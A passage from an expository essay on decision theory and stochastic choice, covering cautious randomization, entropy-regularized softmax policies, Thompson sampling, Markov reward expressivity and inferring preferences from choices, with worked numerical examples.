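An agent can prefer to randomize for reasons other than fairness. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent who cares only about money and still prefers to randomize, because she isn't sure which utility function to use.

Their model uses certainty equivalents. The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sum of money that the agent would find exactly as good as the lottery if she received it for certain. In the Cautious Stochastic Choice model, the agent has a set W of utility functions. She works out the certainty equivalent of a lottery *p* under each of them and takes the smallest:

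V(p) = min over v in W of v⁻¹(Eₚ[v])

Here Eₚ[v] is the expected utility of *p* under *v*, and v⁻¹ turns it back into money. The agent chooses whichever mixture of the available options has the highest V.

Suppose Alice has two utility functions for money. Under utility 1, each dollar adds 1 up to $20 and 0.2 after that. Under utility 2, each dollar adds 1 up to $60 and 0.1 after that. She can choose between two lotteries:

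- *p* pays $20 with probability 0.75 and $100 otherwise.
- *q* pays $60 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise.

Under utility 1, $100 is worth 20 + 0.2 × 80 = 36, so *p* has an expected utility of 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 36 = 24. A guaranteed $40 is also worth 24, so the certainty equivalent is $40. The other figures follow in the same way.

| Lottery | Certainty equivalent under utility 1 | Under utility 2 | V (the smaller of the two) |
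|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | $40 | $31 | $31 |
| *q* | $32 | $48 | $32 |
| Half *p*, half *q* | $36 | $39.50 | $36 |
| 64% *p*, 36% *q* | $37.12 | $37.12 | $37.12 |

Alice prefers a mixture to either lottery because *p* is poor under utility 2 and *q* is poor under utility 1, while the mixture is tolerable under both. The best mixture equalizes the two certainty equivalents, so she chooses *p* 64% of the time.

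Randomizing is only a means to an end for Alice. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues assume that the agent judges a mixture by the final probabilities of the prizes, whether she or someone else tosses the coin. In a more general version of the model, they prove that an agent's choices fit some ranking of this kind if and only if they meet a condition called Rational Mixing, which treats a menu as offering every mixture of its options. Suppose the mixture Alice chose from a second menu was also available from the first. Then her choice from the first menu should be at least as good as anything on the second. The second menu must therefore not contain a mixture that is plainly better than that choice, meaning one with at least as high a chance of reaching any given sum and a higher chance for some. The condition also covers longer chains of menus.

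The model predicts that adding an option to a menu can make an existing option more likely to be chosen, which can't happen under random utility. Suppose Alice can choose between *p* and a certain $35. Any share of *p* lowers V, so she always takes the $35. If *q* is also available, she mixes *p* and *q* and never takes the $35, so the probability of *p* rises from 0 to 64%. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, when the underlying ranking is continuous, an agent who randomizes for any reason beyond indifference must behave this way on some menus. An experimenter can therefore distinguish deliberate randomization from changing taste.

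The model also connects randomizing with Allais's gambles. Caution lowers the agent's valuation of most lotteries but not of a guaranteed sum, which has the same certainty equivalent under every utility function. This gives guaranteed sums an advantage like the one the $2,400 had for many people. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that, when the number of utility functions is finite, the agent sometimes strictly prefers to randomize if and only if she sometimes favours certainty in this way.

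It is less clear that Alice ought to be cautious. If she doesn't know which utility function is right, she could average them instead of taking the worst case. With equal weights, *p* has an average expected utility of 27.5 and *q* has 35.2, so she would choose *q* every time. Averaging assumes that the two functions share a scale, which she might dispute. But the cautious rule needs a justification too, and the axioms only describe how an agent who follows it will choose.

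### When the coin has landed

Suppose Alice tosses a coin to choose between *p* and *q*, and it lands on *p*. She valued the toss at $36 but values *p* at only $31, so she has a reason to toss again. *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences* (Dekel, Safra and Segal, 1991) sets out this difficulty. It is worse when the agent prefers one of the options, as Alice prefers *q* to *p*, because she would never choose *p* over *q* herself and has no reason to accept *p* when the coin lands on it.

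She could also lose money. Suppose someone charges her $1 for another toss and takes the dollar from whatever she wins. The half-and-half mixture is still worth about $33.10 after the fee, so she pays regardless of which lottery she holds. (This counts a loss of $1 as −1 under both utility functions.) After the second toss she again has *p* or *q*, which she could have had at the start without paying. Another dollar would use up the remaining gain, so she pays only once.

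Alice does no better if she foresees all this. She will still swap *p* for *q* whenever she can, so tossing the coin just gives her *q*, which is worth $32. She can get the $36 only if she can commit to the result of the toss.

Machina replied that the objection uses the wrong preferences after the toss, because the agent should take account of the risk she has already borne. When the coin lands on *p*, Alice shouldn't compare *p* with *q* as if the toss had never happened. Keeping *p* is part of a plan worth $36, while switching to *q* would mean taking *q* whichever way the coin lands, a plan worth $32. So she keeps *p* and won't pay for another toss.

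This is clearly right for the parent. If the elder child wins the treat on a coin toss and her younger brother demands another toss, the parent can answer that he has already had his chance, and tossing again would be unfair to his sister.

It is harder to accept for Alice, who cares only about money. The money she might have won if the coin had landed the other way is no longer available, so it is unclear why it should affect what she does now. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) defends agents like her by distinguishing attitudes to risk that are ends from those that are only ways of getting good outcomes. If agents' attitude to risk is one of their ends, losing money in a sequence of choices doesn't show that they are irrational, since money was not all they wanted. The parent fits this description, but Alice fits it only if she values the spread of risks for itself,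 and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues don't say that she does.

Economists have reached different conclusions about which preferences allow an agent to carry out its plans, because they make different assumptions about what happens after the toss. Dekel and colleagues report results ranging from Machina's, which allows any preferences, to others that allow only expected utility. Intermediate conditions allow some violations of independence but rule out a strict preference for mixing. Dekel and colleagues also show that Machina's approach conflicts with backward induction, the usual method of solving a game by starting from the last move. That method requires judging each later stage by itself, whereas Machina's agent has to remember what might have happened earlier.

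Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, considers various ways to justify choosing at random and concludes that all of them are hard to defend without accepting some difficult consequences. An artificial agent might avoid the problem of reconsidering after the coin toss more easily than a person. The program that books Alice's table could toss the coin and make the booking in a single step, leaving no time to reconsider. This makes the plan possible to carry out, but Alice still needs a reason to want the mixture.

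### A bonus for spreading choices

In the cautious model, the agent likes a mixture because of the prizes it leads to. Another kind of model attaches a reward directly to the choice probabilities. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study an agent who sets the probabilities P(x) of the options on a menu so as to maximize

Σ [u(x) · P(x) − c(P(x))]

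The first term is ordinary expected utility. The function *c* is a convex penalty, which rises more and more steeply as an option's probability increases, so an agent can do better by spreading probability over several options. Fudenberg and colleagues call this model additive perturbed utility and show that either of two conditions on choice characterizes it. One of these conditions is a weaker form of IIA.

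The choice of *c* determines the form of the randomizing. If c(P) = (1/β) · P · ln P, the total bonus is the entropy of the agent's choices divided by β, and the result is the softmax rule. If c(P) = P², the agent divides its choices between two options according to

P(first) = 1/2 + (u₁ − u₂)/4

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. With a gap of 0.20, Alice goes to the first bar 55% of the time under either cost, taking β = 1 for the entropy.

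Unlike the cautious agent, an agent with additive perturbed utility never becomes more likely to pick an option when others are added to the menu. But the formula by itself doesn't explain why anyone should want to randomize. Fudenberg and colleagues mainly offer a way to model behaviour, and one could read *c* as the effort of avoiding mistakes as easily as a taste for variety.

### Different axioms for chance and choice

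Tolpin and Dobkin asked why the second-best action should get any probability, and refused to treat the softmax rule as a law of nature. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) derives the softmax rule from axioms to try to justify the entropy bonus as a rule for how agents should choose.

The independence axiom seems to rule out a preference for randomizing. If Alice goes to the first bar with probability 0.55, independence seems to require that her evening be worth the average of the two bars' values, weighted 55 to 45, but an entropy bonus makes it worth more. Pitis avoids the conflict by distinguishing chance from choice. Independence applies to lotteries, where the environment decides what happens next, while other axioms apply when the agent has options to choose from.

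Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms cover only lotteries over deterministic plans. A further axiom, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to rank plans the same way before and after its first action. Together, these axioms give a reward for each action and a discount factor for what follows. Pitis also assumes that the agent still averages over chance events when they lead to further choices. Every available action *a* then has a value *q*, which combines its reward and what is likely to follow. The remaining axioms concern π, the probabilities with which the agent picks its actions, and V, the value of having the whole menu.

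- Policy IIA: the ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on the difference between their values.
- Value IIA: an option's probability depends only on how much value the menu would lose without that option.
- Policy monotonicity: a better option always gets a higher probability than a worse one.
- Value monotonicity: improving an option never makes the menu worth less.

Pitis proves that an agent with at least three possible actions meets these conditions if and only if, for some β above 0,

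π(a) = exp(βqₐ) / Σ exp(βq_b)

V = Σ π(a) · qₐ + H(π)/β = (1/β) · ln Σ exp(βqₐ)

where H(π) = −Σ π(a) · ln π(a) is the entropy. The proof goes roughly as follows.

1. Write ψ(d) for the ratio of two options' probabilities when their values differ by *d*. The ratio of *a* to *c* is the ratio of *a* to *b* times the ratio of *b* to *c*, so ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) · ψ(d₂). The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, which gives the softmax rule. Luce used the same argument.
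2. Write f(π) for the value lost by removing an option that has probability π. On a menu of two, removing either option leaves the other alone, so V = q₁ + f(π₂) = q₂ + f(π₁). By the softmax rule, f(π₁) − f(π₂) must then equal (1/β) · ln(π₁/π₂).
3. One can build a menu of three by starting with the first option and adding the second and then the third, or the third and then the second. Both orders have to give the same V, and this is another equation for *f*.
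4. The only function that satisfies both equations is f(π) = −(1/β) · ln(1 − π).
5. Adding the options one at a time, the logarithms mostly cancel and leave V = q₁ − (1/β) · ln π₁. For softmax probabilities, this equals the average value plus the entropy divided by β.

For example, suppose the first bar has a value of 0.20 and the second a value of 0, with β = 1. Alice goes to the first bar 55% of the time. The average value of her evenings is 0.11 and the entropy is 0.69, so having both bars open is worth 0.80. If the second bar closes, she loses 0.60, which is −ln(0.55), and is left with the first bar's 0.20.

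### The value of being able to choose

Pitis interprets the bonus as an option premium, the extra value of choosing an action rather than having it imposed. A friend's random schedule that sends Alice to the first bar on 55% of evenings is worth 0.11 to her, compared with 0.80 when she chooses for herself. Pitis argues that an agent should like making its own random choices at least as much as a lottery with the same results, because it can still change its mind when it makes the choices itself.

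The cautious Alice cares only about the final probabilities, so she would be content with the schedule if it had the right proportions. Pitis's Alice wants to make the choice herself, and a coin toss that somebody else offers her is worth no more to her than the average value of its outcomes.

Options are often valuable. If Alice might learn in the afternoon which band is playing, she is better off with two bars open than with one. But an ordinary maximizer also values options for this reason. How much it values them depends on what it might learn, which needn't be related to the entropy of its choices. Pitis's formula includes the bonus even if Alice will learn nothing. The bonus is more than three times the gap in value between the two bars, whatever β one uses to explain her 55%.

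The bonus affects behaviour in longer tasks, because the agent counts it when deciding where to go next. Suppose Alice can spend the evening in this town or in another town, whose only bar has a value of 0.50. The choice of bars in this town is worth 0.80 including the bonus, so she chooses this town 57% of the time. A reward maximizer would always go to the other town, because it has the better bar.

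Pitis accepts that the axioms relate choice probabilities to the value of options but don't explain why choice is valuable. The usual reasons for randomizing, such as exploring or coping with missing information, don't single out the softmax rule or a particular β either. Pitis concludes that a designer deciding whether to use the entropy bonus is deciding whether the agent should value its own ability to choose.

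### How much Value IIA assumes

Policy IIA and monotonicity are enough to derive the softmax rule. Turning that rule into a bonus also requires Value IIA, which Pitis describes as a strong assumption that much of the result depends on.

The argument for Value IIA is that two removals with the same effect on the agent's choices should also have the same effect on value. Under the softmax rule, removing an option with a probability of 20% multiplies the probabilities of all the others by 1/0.8, whatever else is on the menu. But it isn't clear why the effect on value should also be the same. Alice's second bar might have a probability of 20% because it is much worse than a single rival, or because it is one of five equally good bars. In the second case she could lose it without missing anything, yet Value IIA requires her to mind the loss equally in both cases.

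Valuing a menu at the plain average fails this test. With several equally good options, removing one leaves the average unchanged, but the probability of each option depends on how many there are. The average also violates value monotonicity when combined with the softmax rule. If Alice's two options are worth 0 and −10 and the worse one improves to −2, she picks it more often, and at β = 1 her average falls from about 0 to −0.24. But in a single decision, an agent that follows the softmax rule and values its menus at the average behaves exactly like Pitis's agent, so we can't tell from Alice's 55% whether an evening with both bars open is worth 0.80 or 0.11 to her.

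Pitis gives two alternatives to Value IIA that lead to the same result. One is the assumption that a small improvement in an option raises the menu's value by the size of the improvement times the probability of choosing that option. The other is to assume additive perturbed utility from the start. Given the other axioms, all three assumptions are equivalent, so anyone who doubts Value IIA has the same reason to doubt the other two.

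The theorem also doesn't show that a rational agent should randomize, because policy monotonicity already requires it. With three options of different value, the second-best must get a higher probability than the worst, so its probability can't be zero. An agent that always takes the best option meets Value IIA except when there are ties, and Pitis excludes it only because it gives the second-best and the worst the same probability. A reward-first theorist will say that both should get zero.

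Pitis also starts with a ranking of deterministic plans, derives rewards from it, and then derives choice probabilities from the rewards. The derivation therefore supports randomizing, but not Tolpin and Dobkin's claim that choice probabilities come first.

### Plainly worse options

Under the softmax rule, every option has some chance of being chosen, however bad it is. If Alice chooses the first of two bars 55% of the time, and we replace the second with an option whose reward is ten times as far below the first bar's, she would still choose that option 12% of the time. The option could be the first bar with a cover charge and no music, so it is hard to explain her choice as a wish for variety.

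A higher β makes such choices rarer, but it also changes the choices that seemed sensible. At ten times the original β, Alice would pick the bad option about once in 500 million evenings, but she would go to the first bar on 88% of ordinary evenings instead of 55%. Pitis proves that, with ordinary discounting, an agent's actual expected reward never falls as β rises, so making its choices more random never increases that reward.

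In unusual tasks, choosing bad options can do more harm. Pitis describes an agent that repeatedly chooses between a safe action, with a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.5, and a risky one, with a reward of −25 and a discount factor of 2. A discount factor above 1 makes the future count for more than the present. Always choosing the safe action is best and gives a total value of 20. But a softmax agent always gives the risky action some probability, and when β is below about 0.38, the equation for the agent's value has no finite solution. Pitis solves this problem by adding an axiom under which the distant future stops mattering whatever the agent does.

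Another response is to change the cost function. With c(P) = P², Alice still goes to the first bar 55% of the time, but an option worse than the first by ten times the gap between the two bars gets zero probability. This rule violates IIA. Suppose a third bar opens that is exactly as good as the second. Her probabilities become 40%, 30% and 30%, so the ratio of the first bar to the second rises from 1.22 to 1.33. Pitis regards such rules as qualitatively different from the softmax rule. Whether that counts against them depends on how attractive IIA is, and Pitis accepts that IIA fails when options resemble one another.

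The cautious agent doesn't have this problem because, as Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues point out, the best mixture never includes a dominated option. Replacing that option with the one that dominates it would always improve the result. So the objection to choosing plainly worse options applies to the softmax rule, and one can still defend other forms of deliberate randomization.

### Agents that forget

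The agents discussed so far could all carry out a deterministic plan easily. In *Why Be Random?*, Icard (2021) asks what changes when an agent has limited resources. Icard begins with a driver approaching a stop sign at an empty intersection. Driving through would save time and fuel, but a patrol officer might be watching, and the question is whether it could make sense to toss a coin. On the usual Bayesian view, the driver should estimate the chance of a fine and do whatever is better on average, so a coin is useful only for breaking ties. Icard grants that this argument is strong but finds a deep connection between randomizing and limits on memory.

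Bob does better by randomizing his breakfasts if he can't remember what he has been eating. His best plan is three mornings of eggs and then two of porridge, for an average reward of 2.60, but he needs that memory to follow it. Without it, he could always eat the same thing, but he would soon tire of it and his average would fall towards 0. Choosing at random each morning, with a 55% chance of eggs, gives him most of the variety of his best plan and an average of about 1.96.

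This doesn't violate independence. Bob would gain nothing by tossing a coin once and eating the winning breakfast for the rest of his life, but tossing it every morning produces sequences of meals that neither fixed habit can produce. The rewards are also ordinary, and if Bob kept a diary, he should stop randomizing. So a forgetful agent has a good reason to act randomly, but its randomness makes up for a limitation and doesn't express a preference for 55%.

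Shao (2025) defends coin tosses in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, arguing that they have a psychological benefit that other ways of making an arbitrary choice lack. A reward-first theorist can also accept this by counting the benefit as part of the outcome.

### Geometric averages

Scott Garrabrant (2022) proposes a broader alternative to expected utility in *Geometric Rationality*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. He groups together methods that maximize a geometric average where expected utility theory uses an ordinary average. The geometric average of several numbers is the exponential of their average logarithm, so a single zero makes the average zero.

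This gives the parent a reason to toss the coin. Let *x* be the elder child's chance of getting the treat and 1 − *x* the younger's. The ordinary average of the two chances is 1/2 whatever the parent does. The geometric average is √(x(1 − x)), which is 0 if she picks a child herself and reaches its maximum of 1/2 when the children have equal chances.

The post *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* applies the same idea to an agent that is learning. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 55% chance that the first bar has the better band and a 45% chance that the second does. If she goes to the first with probability *x*, her chance of hearing the better band is 0.55x + 0.45(1 − x), which is highest at x = 1. If she instead maximizes the geometric average x^0.55 · (1 − x)^0.45, the best *x* is 0.55, so she chooses each bar with the probability she assigns to its having the better band.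 This is Thompson sampling, which people usually define without a geometric average.

Thompson sampling doesn't help her tonight, since it puts her in the right bar 50.5% of the time instead of 55%. Its advantage comes from what she learns. The post describes an agent with a nearly correct picture of the world, except that it believes a certain action will get it eaten by wolves. If it always does what seems best, it may never try that action and discover its mistake. Under some conditions, an agent using Thompson sampling takes the best action with a probability that approaches 1. But the randomness disappears as the agent learns, so Thompson sampling doesn't justify choosing an option 55% of the time permanently.

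A commenter on the post raised an objection using a suitcase with a six-digit lock. Guessing the right combination earns 10, a wrong guess earns 1 and passing earns 9. Passing is sensible, since a guess earns barely more than 1 on average. But whatever the combination is, guessing it would earn more than passing. So if each combination counts as a separate hypothesis, Thompson sampling always guesses.

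The agent would pass if it treated the unknown combination as chance within a single hypothesis, because it would then use an ordinary average. The result therefore depends on where one draws the boundary between the two kinds of average. The post says where to draw it depends on context, and warns that an agent with too many small groups might never really maximize anything.

The same question arises about Alice's moods, and the mathematics doesn't settle it. If her sociable side and her quiet side are like two children, each with a claim on her evenings, then by a geometric average with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, she should divide her evenings exactly as she does. If they are considerations she can weigh against each other, she should add them up and go to whichever bar comes out ahead.

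## What each representation can and cannot express

At β = 1, Alice's 55% and a reward gap of 0.20 describe the same behaviour. For a single choice between two bars, Tolpin and Dobkin and their opponents therefore disagree almost entirely about notation. With more options or longer tasks, some behaviour can be expressed in one notation but not the other.

### Where the translation works

Suppose Alice spends 44%, 36% and 20% of her evenings at three bars, and we know she follows the softmax rule with β = 1. Taking logarithms of these shares and setting the third bar's utility to 0 gives utilities of 0.79, 0.59 and 0. Putting these back into the softmax rule gives the original percentages. The translation loses no information in either direction, so it can't show which description is basic.

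Utilities can also be probabilities. On von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale, the second bar's utility of 0.75 means that Alice finds it exactly as good as a lottery with a 75% chance of the first bar and a 25% chance of an evening at home.

Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1995), in *Expected Utility without Utility*, extend this idea to every lottery. If we scale a utility function for money to run from 0 to 1, it has the same mathematical form as a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a random quantity is at most *x*. We can therefore imagine a random target V with

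U(x) = P(V ≤ x)

If the target V is independent of the lottery X, the expected utility of X equals P(X ≥ V). Maximizing expected utility is then the same as maximizing the chance of doing at least as well as the target.

For example, let Alice's utility for $x, up to $100, be √(x/100). A certain $25 has a utility of 0.5, so it meets the target half the time. A coin flip between $100 and nothing also meets it half the time, because $100 always does and $0 never does, so Alice is indifferent between the flip and the $25. A certain $50 meets the target 71% of the time, so she prefers it to the coin flip, although both pay $50 on average. She avoids risk because her target is more likely to be low than high, so the first few dollars raise her chance of meeting it more than later ones do. The difference between the utilities of two sums is the chance that the target lies between them.

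Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that the target could stand for what the agent would get by opting out, a minimum it needs but doesn't know exactly, or a fair result for someone in its position, but they admit that none of these fully convinces them. The equivalence also requires the target to be independent of the bets. For example, Alice might only want to do as well as a colleague who gets $100 if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. Expected utility gives the same value to a bet that pays her $100 if the coin lands heads and one that pays her $100 if it lands tails, but the first always meets her target and the second meets it half the time.

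None of this supports the probability-first view, because these are probabilities of meeting a target, not choice probabilities. The first bar always meets Alice's target and the second meets it 75% of the time, so she should go to the first bar every evening.

### Behaviour that no reward can require

Splitting her evenings between the two bars never gives Alice more reward than always going to the better one. A 55/45 policy can therefore be optimal only if both bars give the same reward, in which case every other split is optimal too.

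A reward that depends on the past can require a person to choose an option with a certain frequency, but it cannot require them to choose at random. Under the reward for Bob's breakfasts, having eggs 60% of the time was optimal, and he did this by following a fixed cycle.

Rewards also can't express some tasks that involve no randomness. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. They proved that each kind includes tasks no Markov reward can express. They considered only deterministic policies, and rewards that depend on the current state and action, and in some cases the next state.

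One example has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose each action in exactly one state. Suppose Alice wants to visit one of two bars on Friday and the other on Saturday, in either order. Let f₁ and f₂ be the rewards for visiting bars 1 and 2 on Friday, and s₁ and s₂ the rewards for visiting them on Saturday.

- The acceptable plans earn f₁ + s₂ and f₂ + s₁.
- The unacceptable plans earn f₁ + s₁ and f₂ + s₂.

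The two acceptable plans and the two unacceptable plans both add up to f₁ + f₂ + s₁ + s₂, so the acceptable plans can't both be better than the unacceptable ones. The same problem arises for a robot on a grid that must keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike.

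Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals as behaviour, because an agent would then need no intelligence beyond carrying out a given policy. This is a reasonable objection to treating every set of policies as a goal. But wanting to visit a different bar each night is a preference about what happens, and no Markov reward can express it. It violates their temporal γ-indifference axiom, because the bar Alice chooses on Friday reverses her ranking of the bars for Saturday.

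A designer can fix this example by including Friday's bar in Saturday's state and rewarding the agent for choosing a different one. But as long as the agent can observe the state, adding information to it never makes a random policy the only optimal one.

Choice probabilities don't express Alice's weekend any better. If she chooses each bar with a probability of 50% on each night, independently, she goes to the same bar twice on half of all weekends. A distribution over whole plans works, with 50% on each acceptable plan. Tolpin's 2026 model has a distribution over whole policies, but it calculates their probabilities from rewards. If those rewards are Markov and the second night's reward doesn't depend on Friday's bar, the product of the two acceptable plans' probabilities equals the product of the two unacceptable plans' probabilities. So if the acceptable plans are equally probable, the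 unacceptable ones together get at least half of the probability.

### Strength of preference

The log-odds of a choice are 4.6 when its probability is 99%, 6.9 at 99.9% and infinite at 100%. Choices that never vary therefore give the order of the options but not the distances between them, as with the six cents that nearly everyone picks over five. Lotteries can measure those distances, but a probability-first theorist who uses them needs choice probabilities for lotteries as well as for outcomes.

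Absolute prohibitions are easier to translate. In the sailing experiment, Tolpin and Dobkin gave sailing directly into the wind an infinite cost, which corresponds to a probability of zero.

With real data, it is also hard to tell a probability of 100% from a slightly lower one. If Alice went to the first bar on all of the last 100 evenings, her true probability of going there could still be 97%, which would produce such a record about 5% of the time. At β = 1, the reward gap could therefore be anything from about 3.5 upwards.

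When choices do vary, they determine only the product of β and the reward gap. The zero point and unit of utility remain open, as they do in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, but ratios of gaps are still meaningful. In the three-bar example, whatever β is, the gap between the first and third bars is 3.9 times the gap between the first and second. Prices can provide a unit. If taking a dollar off the bill at the second bar lowers Alice's log-odds of choosing the first bar by 0.05, the gap of 0.20 is worth about $4 to her.

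The unknown β causes more trouble when we compare people. Suppose Alice goes to the first bar 55% of the time, a friend goes to the second bar 88% of the time, and we have to choose one bar for both of them. Their log-odds are 0.20 and 2.0. If they have the same β, the friend's preference is ten times as strong as Alice's, and we should choose the second bar. But if the friend's β is 20 times Alice's, the friend chooses more consistently but has a preference only half as strong, so we should choose the first. Using log-odds to compare the strength of people's preferences assumes that they all have the same β.

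### Choices that go round in a circle

Suppose Alice is offered two bars at a time and chooses A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time. If the bar with the higher utility is always chosen more than half the time, A must have a higher utility than B, B than C, and C than A, which is impossible.

The softmax rule fails for the same reason. The odds of A over B are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and so are the odds of B over C. Under the softmax rule, the odds of A over C must be the product, 2.25, so Alice should choose A over C 69% of the time, but she chooses it 40% of the time. Pitis's derivation of the softmax rule relies on this multiplication of odds.

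Changing tastes can explain the circle. Suppose Alice has one ranking each evening, and her rankings over 15 evenings are as follows.

| Ranking, best first | Evenings | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | yes | yes | no |
| B, C, A | 4 | no | yes | yes |
| C, A, B | 4 | yes | no | yes |
| A, C, B | 1 | yes | no | no |
| B, A, C | 1 | no | yes | no |
| C, B, A | 1 | no | no | yes |

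Each of the last three columns has nine evenings marked "yes", which is 60%. She never has a circular preference on any single evening.

This explanation works only when the three probabilities add up to at most 2, because no ranking has "yes" in all three columns. At 60% each they add up to 1.8, but at 70% each they would add up to 2.1, so no distribution over rankings can produce them. If all three probabilities are equal, they can be at most two thirds.

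Even if people don't choose like this, the possibility matters for Tolpin and Dobkin's conjecture. They describe rewards as an indirect way to encode probabilistic preferences, but no set of rewards for A, B and C can encode these choice probabilities. A list of choice probabilities can include any circle, even one where each option is chosen over the next 100% of the time. But because the list allows any combination, we can't use it to predict the third comparison from the other two. A reward-first theorist could fit the circle by treating "A when B was available" and "A when C was available" as different outcomes, but could then no longer make that prediction either.

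### Random rewards and repeated choices

Several methods derive choice probabilities from rewards, and they agree for a single choice when the rewards are certain. Tolpin uses two small examples to show where they differ.

In one example, the agent chooses once between two actions. Each action gives a reward of 1 with some probability *r* and otherwise 0. Tolpin's distribution over policies averages the reward before taking the exponential, so an action gets a weight of exp(r). Adding an entropy bonus to the expected reward gives the same result. The older method, which conditions on an optimality variable, takes the exponential of each possible reward and then averages, so the weight is r·e + (1 − r). If the two actions' reward probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, the agent chooses the better one with probability 60% under the first two methods and 58% under the third.

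The difference grows with the rewards. Suppose the first bar always gives Alice a reward of 5, while the second gives her 10 or 0 with equal chances. Both are worth 5 on average, so under the first two methods she goes to each bar half the time. Under the optimality-variable method, the second bar has a weight of (e¹⁰ + 1)/2, or about 11,000, against about 148 for the first. She goes to the second bar 98.7% of the time, as if she could count on getting the 10.

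In Tolpin's other example, the agent may face the same choice again. Suppose Alice is standing outside a bar. If she goes in, she gets a reward of 1 and the evening ends. If she walks round the block, she gets no reward. Half the time the walk brings her back to the door, and otherwise she goes home.

There are two deterministic policies, "go in" and "keep walking", with expected returns of 1 and 0. Tolpin's distribution gives "go in" a probability of e/(1 + e), or 73%. With an entropy bonus, coming back to the door is valuable in itself, because it gives Alice another choice and another bonus. The value V of standing at the door satisfies

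V = ln[exp(V/2) + e]

which gives V ≈ 1.60. A walk is therefore worth half of this, 0.80, and going in is worth 1, so the softmax rule has her go in 55% of the time. If the walk brought her back 90% of the time, this figure would fall to 22%, while Tolpin's would stay at 73%.

Tolpin attributes the difference to commitment. In his model, an agent that has drawn "keep walking" makes the same choice at every return, whereas the agent with the entropy bonus chooses again each time. Commitment also affects how often Alice gets into the bar.

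| How Alice chooses | Goes in on first arrival | Gets in eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Draws one policy and keeps to it | 73% | 73% |
| Draws again at each arrival, with the same probability | 73% | 84% |
| Follows the policy with the entropy bonus | 55% | 71% |

The first two rows have the same choice probability at the door but different results. To describe behaviour fully in longer tasks, we therefore need to know both the choice probability for every state and whether the agent draws again when it returns to a state.

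### Risk aversion and noise

In *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (2018), Apesteguia and Ballester show that a more risk-averse agent can be more likely to choose the riskier of two gambles when a standard random utility model adds noise to expected utility.

Suppose an agent can choose between $20 for certain and a coin flip that pays either $10 or $35. Economists often use the utility function x^(1−r)/(1−r), where a higher *r* means more risk aversion. The table compares two agents that follow the softmax rule with β = 100.

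| | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain sum as good as the coin flip | $15.56 | $13.60 |
| Utility of $20 minus expected utility of the coin flip | 0.0143 | 0.0015 |
| Probability of choosing the coin flip | 19% | 46% |

The agent with *r* = 3 values the coin flip less but chooses it more than twice as often. As *r* rises, this formula makes the utilities of all these sums more similar, while the noise stays the same size. A very risk-averse agent would therefore choose almost at random.

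This can mislead a researcher who estimates risk aversion from choices. A person who takes the coin flip 46% of the time might be extremely risk-averse or close to risk-neutral, and Apesteguia and Ballester warn that estimates from such models may be biased. The two measures of preference also conflict, since the agent with r = 3 dislikes the gamble more when judged by the certain sums but less when judged by the log-odds.

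One solution is to make *r* itself random. The agent then takes the coin flip whenever its *r* is below about 0.66, the point of indifference, so shifting the whole distribution of *r* upwards makes the agent take the coin flip less often. Another solution keeps additive noise but applies the softmax rule to the certain sums in dollars, which also gives the right order. Both solutions keep an underlying utility, so the anomaly counts against one kind of noise, not against the reward-first view as a whole.

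### What choices reveal about wants and beliefs

Tolpin and Dobkin define preferences through choices under clairvoyance so that false beliefs don't distort them. Marklund and Van Roy's work on comparing short clips of behaviour suggests that correct beliefs aren't enough.

Let V again be the reward the person expects after a clip ends. Suppose the first clip has a reward of 0 and ends in a state with V = 1, while the second has a reward of 0.5 and ends in a state with V = −1. Adding V to the reward gives scores of 1 and −0.5, so under the softmax rule at β = 1 the person chooses the first clip 82% of the time. A learning program that ignores V and is trained on enough such pairs may assign the higher reward to the action in the first clip. Marklund and Van Roy point out that this can happen even when V is completely accurate.

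Tolpin and Dobkin's definition of Alice's wish to meet Bob also requires that she would otherwise be equally likely to visit either bar, which removes every other reason for choosing between them. The equivalent for clips, which is much easier to arrange than clairvoyance, is to compare only clips that end in the same state, so that V cancels out. The person's beliefs about the future then don't affect the choice, even if they are false.

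For longer tasks, Tolpin and Dobkin propose a distribution over the states an agent would like to reach next. This distribution doesn't have the same protection. It doesn't separate a chess player's wish to win from a liking for capturing queens.

Marklund and Van Roy tested their method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The program learned the same reward function from both. When the two clips in each pair ended on different squares, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both clips ended on the same square.

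The simulated people followed the same rule that the program assumed, so the experiment shows that the method is consistent, not that real people choose this way. If people instead judge each move by how far it falls short of the best available one, and their beliefs about the environment are false, Marklund and Van Roy's method doesn't recover people's goals, and neither do the two alternatives they compare it with.

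People may also still be finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from someone who is learning from experience. Their answer depends on the kind of learner.

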